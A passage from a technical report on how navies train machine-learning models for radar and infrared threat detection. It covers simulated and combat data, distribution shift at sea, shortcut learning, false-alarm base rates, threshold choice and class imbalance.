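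The team then varied the ground surface, whose roughness affects the image because some radar waves bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return. They simulated 30 different surfaces and trained classifiers on them separately. Leaving this variation out of the training data could lower accuracy by more than 4%. Training on all 30 surfaces together, a total of 648,000 images, gave an accuracy of 87%. The gain over 86% is small, but developers no longer have to guess which surface will match the real one. At sea the surface also moves, and Camus and colleagues eventually want to simulate a boat on the waves.

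Results in this field depend heavily on how closely the simulation matches the test. Inkawhich and colleagues reached almost 95% on real images from SAMPLE, a public collection that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. Camus and colleagues report that the result dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable setup. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) identifies two weaknesses of SAMPLE. The collection covers viewing angles from 10° to 80°, less than a fifth of a full circle. Its creators also used detailed knowledge of the measured vehicles to make the simulated ones match, and a navy seldom knows an enemy's missile that well.

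Researchers have also trained a second network to make simulated images look more like measured ones. This approach has also produced scores of almost 95%, but the second network needs real images to learn from. Camus and colleagues report that it cannot improve images of classes it has never seen. It would therefore be of little use for a weapon that nobody has recorded.

Infrared drone detection has a similar gap. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) placed 3D quadcopters in front of AI-generated backgrounds that imitate infrared images. They produced 20,000 labelled scenes and tested three families of detector on 3,000 real infrared images. Detectors trained only on synthetic scenes performed poorly on the real images, but adding as few as 100 real images to the training data improved detection substantially. The synthetic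 scenes usefully supplemented those 100 images but could not replace them.

Some of the gap may come from choices in the simulation. The researchers made the drones glow more strongly against dark backgrounds to keep enough contrast. This probably removed some of the hardest cases, because weak contrast is one of the main difficulties with real infrared images. All the synthetic drones were also quadcopters, whereas many of the drones that ships met in the Red Sea are small fixed-wing aircraft.

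Neither experiment involved a missile or a ship's own sensors, so the scores do not transfer to ship defence. The results do support using simulation for variety and then adjusting the model with whatever real measurements are available. A few dozen recordings of a new drone could be very valuable to a navy that already has a good simulator.

### Recording what ships pass every day

A ship at sea can record real vessels in real weather without actors or targets. The US Navy collects computer-vision data this way with the Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK), which preceded the vessel-recognition system that five destroyers are to receive. DECK's maker, Applied Intuition (2026), announced delivery of the first kit in March. The company told Naval Today that the prototype had collected thousands of hours of training data by October.

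These recordings are unscripted and capture whatever the ships carrying the equipment encounter, so they over-represent those ships' routes, ports and traffic. Labels are harder to get than in an exercise, because camera footage does not show what a distant boat is or what its crew intend. Developers could label large merchant ships automatically, using the identity that these ships broadcast by radio. But many small boats carry no transmitter, and an attacker has good reason to switch one off, so automatic labels would be missing for many of the vessels that matter most to self-defence.

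In an interview with DefenseScoop, Jason Brown, who runs Applied Intuition's defence business, compared the kit to the data systems behind driverless cars. He called driverless cars "a solved problem" because developers continually gather new data and retrain the models. The comparison is reasonable for recognising merchant ships and avoiding collisions. But while a car meets pedestrians and cyclists on ordinary journeys, a destroyer can record for years without coming under attack, so thousands of hours of routine video may contain no missile. Recording for longer in the same waters would not necessarily capture one.

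The Navy also wants to use the recordings for uncrewed vessels. IT Revolution summarises a Navy talk that presented the kit as a way to turn crewed warships into training platforms for uncrewed ones. A small uncrewed boat's cameras sit much closer to the water than a destroyer's, so even real recordings from a destroyer may not match the boat's view.

Ships cannot keep everything they record. In AFCEA's *Data at the Edge*, Captain Jesse Black, who commands the US Naval Research Laboratory, said the Navy must be able to discard data it no longer wants and keep what is still useful. Discarding data can bias the training set. If crews or software delete the uneventful hours, developers lose examples of ordinary traffic and clutter, which a model needs in large numbers to avoid false alarms.

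### Combat recordings from the Red Sea and the Iran war

Of these sources, only combat provides recordings of real enemy weapons launched at real ships. The US Navy has been collecting such recordings since October 2023, when the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea. On 19 October the destroyer USS Carney shot down three cruise missiles. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops the surface fleet's tactics, then set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the region.

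The centre's commander, Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, described its work in Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). Each ship sends a "storyboard" of the engagement from its own perspective and data from its radars, other sensors and combat system. Specialists from the Navy, Johns Hopkins University and Lockheed Martin, maker of the Aegis combat system used on American destroyers, search the material for new enemy behaviour, better sensor settings and possible software fixes.

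The destroyer USS Mason sent the centre about five terabytes of data, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* (2024). An officer quoted there said that getting data from a ship to the analysts might once have taken 55 days and could now take 72 hours. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reported that ships had used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months. An Aegis programme official said in Aviation Week's *MDA, US Navy rapidly updating Aegis following Middle East attacks* that some of the resulting fixes reached ships in two weeks and others in three months.

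Most public statements about reusing these recordings concern people and conventional software. Instructors have put Red Sea clutter and the movements of Houthi drones and missiles into the simulators where officers train. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports that sailors aboard USS Stockdale consulted shore analysts' work on threat data in the hours before an attack. After the 2026 fighting with Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson called watching combat systems perform "an absolute gift". *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) quotes him on adjusting software and tactics, neither of which requires a learned model.

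The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives a more direct account of training on operational data in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), which describes machine learning built into Aegis. Specialists download data from ships' missions, analyse them ashore and use the results to update files of "weights", the usual name for a model's adjustable parameters. One purpose is to help the radar distinguish true threats from other tracks. The company says the process used to take weeks of manual work and now takes hours, and it is working on equipment to process the data aboard ship.

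This goes well beyond the Navy's purchase of cameras that recognise vessels, because it puts a learned component in the system that defends destroyers against missiles and drones. Lockheed Martin's account is promotional, and it gives no error rates and does not identify the missions that supplied the data, so outsiders cannot judge what the model has learned.

Recent combat should have produced plenty of data. Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote in July that naval forces had already stopped hundreds of missiles and drones launched by Iran and its allied groups in 2026 (DefenseScoop, *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*, 2026). But recordings of these weapons may be a poor guide to other opponents' weapons. Marks said that crews in the Red Sea tailored their systems to the current adversary, for example by concentrating on the speeds they were seeing, rather than to weapons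 that China or Russia might fire. Red Sea recordings therefore reflect both Houthi weapons and the sensor settings chosen to find them. Marks also called the Red Sea one of the most difficult areas in the world for radar, so radar clutter recorded there may not be representative of other seas.

Analysts who start from shootdowns can overlook attackers that nobody noticed. Suppose 100 drones approach a group of ships and the crews detect 90. A model trained on examples from those 90 engagements may recognise all 90 drones but still miss faint ones like the other ten. The sensors may have recorded weak traces of those ten that nobody labelled.

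Combat labels are less certain than labels from a test range. A drone that falls into the sea may leave no wreckage, so analysts have to infer its type from the tracks and from what the crew believed at the time. If the crew were wrong and the analysts accept their judgement, the training data will contain a wrong label, and the model will learn from it.

### Borrowed data

Developers who lack naval recordings can use data from shore stations, aircraft and public collections. The people who assembled those collections chose the scenes and labels for other tasks. In the standard MSTAR test, for example, the radar images show vehicles from above, at a downward angle of 17° in the training set and 15° in the test set. A ship's radar observes a low-flying missile almost horizontally, against the sea instead of the ground.

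Public images raise similar problems. Liiv and colleagues used detectors first trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose 80 classes include boat, aeroplane and bird, but no missile. They based their synthetic backgrounds on stock photos and took their real infrared images from six public datasets. Such images often come without details such as range, sensor settings and weather, so a developer may be unable to tell which conditions they cover.

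Training data from a different sensor can still be useful. Liiv and colleagues added nearly 20,000 colour photographs of birds to the early training of some detectors, and 100 infrared images of birds to the later training. This improved drone detection in some configurations, though not for every detector. The researchers attribute the improvement to the greater variety of shapes, but warn that the photographs can also introduce a mismatch.

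### Why recordings go unused

Many recordings that could fill these gaps never reach a developer. In Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025), Stuart Wagner, then the Navy's chief data and AI officer, said that combat aircraft have limited storage and often record over one flight's data on the next. Warships' links to shore are so limited that flying a hard drive home can be faster than transmitting the data. At a steady 10 megabits a second, sending five terabytes would take about 46 days.

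Secrecy also limits the data available to developers. Wagner said that classification rules are numerous, often unclear and sometimes contradictory, so people mark everything as classified to be safe. This probably affects the content of the available data as well as the amount, because navies guard recordings of the most dangerous weapons especially closely. Developers without access to those recordings have to work with ordinary traffic and older threats. Wagner proposed rewriting the rules consistently so that software could apply them directly to the data. Some secrecy will remain necessary because, as Johnson points out, an adversary with access to training data could deliberately corrupt them.

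Developers cannot use data they do not know about, even if someone has saved the data and is free to share them. French, Fukumae and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Data Management for Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Implementation*, a Naval Postgraduate School project. They argued that private companies treat data as a shared resource and that the Navy had failed to do so. They proposed a Central Artificial Intelligence Library to make good data easier to obtain across the service.

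Johnson, who advised the project, describes the library as a central organisation that would help developers find datasets and get authorised access to them. Despite its name, it would not store the data. Its staff would index, validate and audit the data. If no suitable dataset existed, they would help to obtain one, possibly through a fleet exercise or war game.

Leaving the data with their owners would avoid gathering the Navy's secrets in one place. The index could also help developers avoid mismatch if each entry recorded the sensor, location, weather and labelling method. Someone building a small-boat classifier could search for recordings in heavy rain and discover before training that there were none. All this depends on the owners saving their recordings instead of overwriting them, and describing them accurately.

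The Navy's July 2026 strategy for data and AI addresses several of these problems. According to Military Times' *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (2026), its first step is to capture data from sensors and weapons automatically "rather than discarding it". The strategy also aims to make data easy to discover and share, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). It calls for an AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, that would approve wartime changes to data-sharing and classification rules in advance. Wagner noted that each side in Ukraine can counter the other's new techniques within 24 hours, so a recording held for a month awaiting clearance may show tactics the enemy has already abandoned.

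## How the sea, the ship and the sensor change what a model sees

A recording of a boat or a missile also captures the waves behind it, the air between it and the sensor, the motion of the platform and the quirks of the sensor. If any of these differ on another ship, the inputs change while the correct labels stay the same, which is covariate shift in its usual sense. Simple physics explains many of these changes. Researchers measure their effect on a model by training it on one set of real recordings and testing it on another, and the drop in performance ranges from almost none to nearly total.

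### Radar echoes over water

Waves reflect radar pulses, and their echoes, called sea clutter, can mask the echo of a small object near the surface. The strength of the clutter depends on the wind, the height of the waves and the direction of the radar beam relative to them. Breaking crests add brief spikes that resemble echoes from solid objects. If a model is trained on recordings of calm seas, its input in rough weather will contain many more of these spikes than its training data did, and a boat's echo will stand out less.

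The water also acts as a mirror. The radar receives one signal straight from an object and another that has bounced off the sea, and the two paths differ in length by about

2 × antenna height × object height ÷ distance

Radar signals travel between the antenna and a target both directly and by reflection off the sea. A smooth sea inverts the wave it reflects, so the direct and reflected signals largely cancel when their path lengths differ by a whole number of wavelengths. Suppose the wavelength is 3 cm and a boat carries a radar reflector 5 m above the water. After a correction for the Earth's curvature, the most distant of these fades occurs at roughly 6 km for a ship's antenna at 20 m and roughly 23 km for a coastal radar at 100 m. A model trained on the coastal recordings could learn a pattern of fading that the ship's radar does not produce. The pattern also depends on the weather,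 because rough water scatters the reflection and weakens the fading.

The 28 km radar horizon calculated earlier is for ordinary air. Radar waves bend because the air's refractivity, a measure of how much it slows them, falls with height, normally by about 39 units per kilometre. Engineers account for this bending by multiplying the Earth's radius by 157/(157 − G), where G is the fall in refractivity per kilometre. A G of 39 gives the usual factor of 4/3. A G of 100 gives 2.75, which moves the horizon out to about 40 km. If G exceeds 157, the waves bend more sharply than the Earth's surface and stay trapped in a layer called a duct. Humid air just above the sea often forms a shallow duct. The radar may then pick up waves and coastlines far beyond its normal horizon, which adds clutter that recordings made in ordinary air do not contain.

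### Haze, heat and the camera's own processing

Haze reduces contrast exponentially with distance. An object at distance R keeps a fraction e^(−3.9R/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility, the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. A boat 5 km away keeps 38% when the visibility is 20 km, but only 2% when it is 5 km. Droplets of spray blur parts of the picture, and dried salt on the lens scatters sunlight across it.

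An infrared camera depends on temperature differences, so an object as warm as its background almost disappears, an effect called thermal crossover. Some boats are faint anyway, such as fishing boats, which *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026) describes as having weak heat signatures. Open water gives a fairly even background, but near a coast, sunlit rocks, buildings and vehicles fill the picture with warm shapes.

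Most infrared cameras adjust the brightness range of each frame to suit the scene, so if something hot enters the view, the pixel values of everything else can change. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) show a detector losing a drone just after an abrupt change in contrast, although the drone remained visible in the following frames.

### The ship as a source of change

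A rolling ship moves its sensors. If a camera spreads 640 pixels over a 20° field of view, each degree covers 32 pixels, so a 5° roll shifts an object by 160 pixels when the camera faces abeam. When the camera faces forward, the same roll tilts the horizon. *Reliability-aware short-term roll prediction for unmanned surface vehicles* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from a 7-metre boat at sea that rolled about once every two seconds, mostly within 15° of upright. The average roll angle and its spread changed between voyages. A destroyer rolls more slowly and may have stabilised sensor mounts, so images from such a boat would be a poor match for those from a destroyer's cameras.

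A warship also carries radars, radios and jammers close together. Transmissions from one can leak into another's receiver and appear as streaks or false echoes. The crew may use many of them at once during an attack, while a shore trial may use only one radar. The training data therefore probably contains few examples of the strongest interference.

Even two sensors of the same make and model do not produce identical data. Their receivers differ slightly in gain and their lenses in focus, and their components age at different rates. A software update can also change how one of them filters or sharpens the same signal.

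### Testing on recordings from elsewhere

Lenhard and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the camera by using a dataset in which two cameras, made by FLIR and InfraTec, filmed the same drone flights. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding drones without raising false alarms. On the InfraTec test images, a detector trained on InfraTec footage scored 0.690 and one trained on FLIR footage scored 0.459. On the FLIR images, the gap was much smaller, with the FLIR detector scoring 0.625 and the InfraTec detector 0.614. The cameras were different models with different resolutions and slightly different views, so two cameras of the same model would probably show a smaller gap. The results also show that a detector's performance when transferred from one camera to another is a poor guide to performance in the opposite direction.

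The gaps between whole datasets were larger. A detector trained on CST, the largest of the sets used, scored 0.747 on CST's own test images but 0.010 on LRDDv3, whose images were filmed from a drone and show heat in artificial colours instead of grey. Yet a detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.746 on the two-camera dataset, while one trained on the two-camera dataset itself scored 0.685. LRDDv3 has less than half as many training images, so quantity cannot explain its higher score. Changing the training data also affected scores more than changing the detector design. Seven designs trained on CST scored between 0.648 and 0.759 on its test images, whereas one design scored between 0.131 and 0.747 depending on its training dataset.

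The same experiments support the distinction between open sea and coast. On CST, the detector missed 12% of drones against water backgrounds, 64% in building scenes and 68% in urban scenes. Building scenes made up 43% of the training images, so the detector had many examples to learn from. The miss rate rose from 38% to 65% with thermal crossover, although the affected drones may also have been harder to see for other reasons.

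A radar experiment shows how much the sea alone can vary. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China. The radar made one recording of about a minute every hour for three days. The sea state ranged from 2 to 5, roughly from small waves to rough water. The recordings included two steel buoys and passing cargo ships, and the researchers added a simulated target. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and tested it on the other 70.

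The detectors' confidence was a poor guide to their error rate when nobody had labelled the new echoes. When they only had to separate targets from clutter, the error rate implied by their average confidence was off by 32 percentage points on average, with good and poor conditions weighted equally. With five classes, the gap was 38 points. The detectors tended to remain confident in conditions where they made many mistakes, so a crew could not rely on high confidence scores as a sign that the model suited the sea conditions.

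The researchers' own method reduced these gaps to 2 and 6 points by comparing the detector's outputs with the class proportions in training. That comparison works less well if the proportions change, as they would when an enemy launches many drones at once.

### Viewing angle

Some radars reduce an object to a range profile, a line showing how strongly each slice of it reflects at increasing distance. A ship of length L and width W, seen at an angle a from its heading, occupies a length of about

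L × |cos a| + W × |sin a|

in the profile. A ship 100 m long and 15 m wide therefore appears 100 m long from ahead, 81 m at 45° and 15 m from the side. The finer structure is even more sensitive. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles*, examined over 900,000 profiles of more than 700 ships and found that a change of one degree could alter the signal significantly.

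In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026), the same researchers trained a network to tell 100 individual ships apart. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 74% when it was also given the angle. At sea, a radar has to estimate the angle from the ship's movement, and with such estimates accuracy was about 67%. The training and test profiles came from the same ships and the same database, so the experiment does not show how well the network would work with another radar or in other waters.

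*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested the effect of unseen angles using images of 40 civilian vehicle models. The images came from synthetic aperture radar, the imaging technique behind MSTAR, pointed down at the vehicles at 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°. Shaya trained networks at some of these angles and tested them at the others, always with 230 images per vehicle model. Networks trained at a single angle reached 83% to 89% accuracy on held-back images from that angle. Across all the combinations, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

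Adding more angles did not help when the number of images stayed fixed. For tests at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71%, while splitting the images between 15° and 30° gave 64%. A navy that can make only a few more recordings should therefore make them close to the angles it expects, rather than spread them evenly. Adding angles could still help if the total amount of data also grows.

Shaya also tested uneven training data, giving the network images at the test angle for most vehicles but not for a few. At a gap of 45°, it recognised those few only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle. A ship's model might fail in a similar way if its developers had recorded friendly aircraft from every side and an enemy weapon from only a few.

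### Drones and birds

Small drones and birds reflect similar amounts of radar energy, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). A drone's spinning propellers help to distinguish it, because the blades add small, rapid frequency shifts to the echo, known as micro-Doppler. A radar captures more of this pattern when it observes the drone for longer. It can separate frequencies about 10 Hz apart in a tenth of a second, but only those about 100 Hz apart in a hundredth of a second. A classifier trained on data from a radar pointed continuously at one drone may therefore lose its most useful feature on a ship's radar that has to divide its time among many contacts.

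That prediction is based on physics, but the public evidence on transfer comes from cameras. *LRDDv3* (2026) reports that a detector trained on Drone-vs-Bird, a collection of videos for spotting distant drones, had an average precision of 0.484 on a different dataset, Det-Fly. The comparison did not include the detector's score on Drone-vs-Bird, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### When a model recognises the background

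Some of these failures come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the target in training. In the best-known example, a model meant to find tanks supposedly learned to recognise cloudy days instead, because all the photographs of tanks were taken in cloudy weather. Piratla tells this story only as an anecdote, and radar researchers have better evidence of shortcut learning.

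Researchers have warned since 2004 that recognition methods could score well on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicles. Shaya repeated the test with a modern network by blanking out the centre of every image, leaving a border 16 pixels wide that contained no vehicle. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Shaya then used the newer collection of 40 vehicle models to test how such a shortcut affects accuracy in a new place. Shaya trained the networks on images taken on sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from a factory, a city and woodland. One network received whole images, another only the background, and a third only a square around the vehicle. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

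| What the network saw | Accuracy on held-back images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background alone was enough to identify most vehicles in the familiar scenes but was almost useless in the new ones. Hiding it in the new scenes improved accuracy by 8 points, so the background had been misleading the network that saw whole images.

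Accuracy was still far below 94.7% after the background was removed, so the shortcut explains only part of the loss. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45, so much of the ground remained visible. The vehicle's own echo also changes with the ground around it, as it did in the Salsa simulations.

A larger and more specialised model did not solve the problem. SARATR-X had already learned from about 180,000 radar images before Shaya trained it on the same task. The model was slightly better than the first network at identifying vehicles from the background alone, and it scored only 17% on whole images in the new scenes.

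Infrared data also contain shortcuts. Many public drone videos have the time, a heading or crosshairs printed on the picture. Lenhard and colleagues found that their detector sometimes mistook isolated printed characters for drones. Brient and colleagues suspect a subtler shortcut in their set of 100 ships. The radar may have recorded some ships mostly from particular angles, so a model could use the angle to identify a ship.

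Naval trial data can lead to the same mistake when the harmless examples come from elsewhere, as they might for the Solent exercise. Developers could detect this with little effort using Shaya's checks, which only require hiding the object in existing images and testing whether the model still identifies it.

### How much of this applies to a warship

None of these experiments used a warship's sensors, though some are closer to the naval case than others. The Yantai radar measured real waves at a shallow angle, as a ship's radar does. Even from 100 m up, an object 10 km away is only 0.6° below the horizontal, compared with 0.1° from a 20 m mast. But the Yantai radar was stationary and covered one stretch of water for three days. A moving ship will encounter more varied seas, which suggests larger losses in performance, although a modern naval radar may suppress clutter much better. The finding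 about misplaced confidence is more likely to apply to warships than the 32-point figure is.

The vehicle images are less similar to a ship's data, because the radar looked steeply down at objects on land. The results still show that a network can score 97% in familiar scenes and fail in new ones, and there is no obvious reason why sea clutter would prevent the same failure at sea. However, the percentages cannot be used to predict how often a ship's model would fail.

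Merchant ships are easy to record and label. They are also large and slow, so a radar can observe one for many minutes and from several sides. A missile is small, and one heading for the radar's own ship stays almost head-on to the radar throughout. Viewing angle may therefore matter less for that missile than for one crossing towards another ship.

The word "maritime" in a dataset's name can mislead, because the images may come from a satellite rather than a ship. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists several public maritime datasets, including one built from Landsat-8 satellite images. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that one model found between 70% and 93% of targets on three standard datasets, but only 30% on satellite images of ships, with hundreds of times as many false alarms. A detector developed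 for satellite images may do just as badly on images taken from a ship's mast.

### What has reduced the loss

The most established remedy is to adapt an existing model with a modest amount of new data. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for ships that navigate themselves. Developers keep the early layers of a network, which pick out general visual features, and replace and retrain the final layers, which assign the classes. They might do this when moving a model from Antarctic to warm waters, where the vessels, light and image quality differ. Developers can also rotate or darken existing images to imitate new conditions. Adel and colleagues warn that the altered images must represent something real, such as the view from a ship rolling by 10°, and not an upside-down scene.

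Generated images can supply weather that is missing from the training data. *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a balanced set of generated maritime images in varied weather, then adapted to unlabelled real photographs. Accuracy improved most for rare kinds of object and rare weather. The method suits a navy with many unlabelled recordings, but it depends on the generated storms looking like real ones.

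For radar, it may be easier to learn the background than the targets. In *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026), Zang and colleagues first fitted a statistical model to echoes that contained no target, then gave their detector a measure of how far each new echo departed from that model. Together with other changes to the training, this let the detector handle targets more than 13 decibels weaker relative to the clutter, a factor of about 20, than their previous method could. A ship can record empty sea wherever it goes, so refitting the background model would be far easier than obtaining new recordings of missiles, although Zang and colleagues did not design the method for moving between sites. The crew would need to be sure that the sea was empty, or the model would learn to treat a faint contact as background.

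A navy could also keep several models instead of making one work everywhere. Captain Jon Haase, who managed a US Navy programme for underwater drones, told a conference that it would need "a fleet of models" and a register showing which to use in which environment, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*. Each model could then specialise in a narrower range of conditions, but it would have fewer examples to learn from, and somebody aboard would have to recognise when the ship had moved from one model's conditions into another's.

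## Rare threats and threats absent from the data

A navy can record rain and rough seas whenever they occur, but it cannot arrange a real attack. Real threats can therefore be rare in service, in the training data or in both, and the two kinds of scarcity cause different problems.

Missiles are rare in service, even if developers have simulated thousands of them for training. Nearly all the tracks a ship follows in a year belong to airliners, merchant ships and fishing boats, so the crew will get far more false alarms than real ones even if the model recognises missiles well. A sparse threat is one with few or no real examples in the training data, however common it is at sea. An enemy might launch dozens of a new jet-powered drone when developers have recordings of only three, too few for the model to learn much about what it looks like. A weapon may also be missing from both service and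 the training data, because no ship has met it and nobody has recorded it.

Hodge and colleagues draw a similar distinction for a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. More photographs would help the detector learn a rare European sign, but a Chinese sign lies outside the conditions it was meant for. In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, a guide for US Navy buyers, Nagy (2022) calls surprises in battle "unknown-unknowns" and points out that no model is trained to handle them. Nagy uses "sparse data" differently, to mean an input field that stays empty although the sensor works.

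### Why most alarms on patrol are false

Suppose a model catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tracks. In a test with 1,000 threats and 1,000 harmless tracks, it raises 990 correct alarms and one false alarm, so 99.9% of its alarms are right.

Now suppose that on patrol, one track in 100,000 is a threat. Ten million tracks then include 100 threats, and the model detects 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless tracks, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms are for real threats, although its error rates are the same as before.

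The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of a threat beforehand × (share of threats flagged ÷ share of harmless tracks flagged)

The ratio in brackets is 0.99/0.001, or 990. In the test, an alarm raises the odds of a threat from 1:1 to 990:1. On patrol, it raises them from 1:99,999 to about 1:101, so the alarm is strong evidence but the threat remains unlikely.

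A second sensor with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 990 again if its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's. An alarm from both would be right about 91% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller, because an object that looks like a missile to one sensor may also look like one to the other.

Threats can also be rare in real wars. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Iraq launched nine tactical ballistic missiles, according to Pentagon advisory board figures reported by SpaceNews. American Patriot air-defence batteries had to distinguish those missiles from the many aircraft in the sky. A classifier with the error rates above, judging each flight and each missile once, would have raised about 41 false alarms and nine correct ones. Many aircraft probably passed more than one battery, which would have created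 more chances for error.

### Moving the threshold

The threshold rule given earlier compares the probability of a threat with the costs of the two errors. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, uses an equivalent rule that separates the sensor evidence from the rarity of threats. The system should raise an alert when

P(x | threat) ÷ P(x | harmless) > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (share of harmless tracks ÷ share of threats)

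The left side, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often threats produce the sensor reading x than harmless objects do. If threats become more or less common but each class still looks the same to the sensors, which is called label shift, the ratio stays the same and only the threshold on the right has to change.

If a model learned from equal numbers of threats and harmless tracks, and its threat score s is calibrated for that mixture, the likelihood ratio is s/(1 − s). The threshold for s then depends on the share of threats and the relative costs:

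| Share of threats | Miss 9 times as costly as a false alarm | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99991 | 0.99 |

Thresholds such as 0.99991 are hard to use, because developers seldom have enough examples to check whether scores so close to 1 are calibrated. The relative harm of false alarms and missed threats also depends on what the alert triggers. A false alarm that makes a sailor check a camera wastes a few seconds, but one that leads to a launch could destroy an airliner. The same model may therefore need a low threshold for drawing attention to a track and a much higher one for recommending an engagement.

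A threshold that suits a staged attack can work badly on patrol, and vice versa. Suppose a lenient threshold catches 99% of threats and flags 0.1% of harmless tracks, a strict one catches 80% and flags 0.001%, and the penalty is 1 point for each false alarm and 9 for each miss. On a patrol with 10 threats among a million tracks, the expected penalty is about 1,001 points for the lenient threshold, almost all from false alarms, and about 28 for the strict one. In an attack with 50 threats among 100 tracks, it is about 4.6 for the lenient threshold and 90 for the strict one, which misses ten threats.

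Developers who tune the threshold on staged attacks will choose the lenient setting, which will overwhelm the crew with false alarms on patrol. If they tune it during a quiet month, they will choose the strict setting, which is dangerous when an attack begins.

Alsulaimawi proposes estimating the share of threats continuously from the model's own confident outputs, so that the threshold adjusts without labelled data. That may work well for fraud, which happens every day, but a ship can go for weeks without meeting a threat. The estimate would then fall towards zero, and the threshold would be at its strictest when the first missile arrived. It would be safer to let officers set the expected share from intelligence, much as they already enter their engagement doctrine, and lower the threshold before the ship enters dangerous waters.

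### Rebalancing the training data

A new threshold helps little if the model never learned to recognise the threat. Training normally counts every example equally, so 100 missiles among 10,000 harmless tracks have little effect on the total error. A model can be 99% accurate on such data by labelling every track harmless. Brient and colleagues warn that researchers working on ships' radar profiles often overlook this kind of imbalance, although it significantly affects classification.

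*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. A classifier trained on one collection of images and tested on another labelled almost every ship as a cargo ship. It identified 64.5% of the ships correctly overall, but it recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships, 0.3% of the fishing vessels and none of the tankers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those three rates, was 33.3%, the same as for random guessing.

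Developers have several standard remedies for imbalance.

**Resampling** changes the mix of training examples. Developers can repeat each missile track 100 times (oversampling) or discard harmless tracks until only 100 remain (undersampling). A method called SMOTE creates new examples between existing ones. From two similar missile tracks at 280 and 320 m/s, it might create one at 300 m/s.

**Weighted losses** multiply the error on each missile track, for instance by 100, without changing the training data. In principle, this has the same effect as repeating the missile tracks.

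**Recalibration** changes the scores after training. If developers know the share of each class in service, they can apply the label-shift correction described earlier. A score of 0.99 from a model trained on equal numbers of threats and non-threats means odds of 99 to 1. If one track in 1,000 is a threat in service, the odds become 99 to 999, a probability of about 0.09. Developers can also fit a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies, using labelled examples the model has not trained on. Such a curve keeps contacts in the same order, so it cannot make the model better at telling missiles from fishing boats.

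Resampling can make recalibration necessary. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, on five public datasets covering subjects such as credit and income. The average error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with weighting, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.064 with oversampling, but 0.186 with undersampling. Recalibrating with an S-shaped curve after SMOTE reduced the error to 0.021.

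The worst result came from a dataset with 70 ordinary cases for every rare one, where undersampling left about 50 training examples and raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the small number of examples, because a control model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But the control sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of changing the class shares. Liu used decision-tree models and no radar data, so the figures may not carry over to a ship's neural network. The general warning still applies to naval developers, because Nagy advises them to balance their training data by class.

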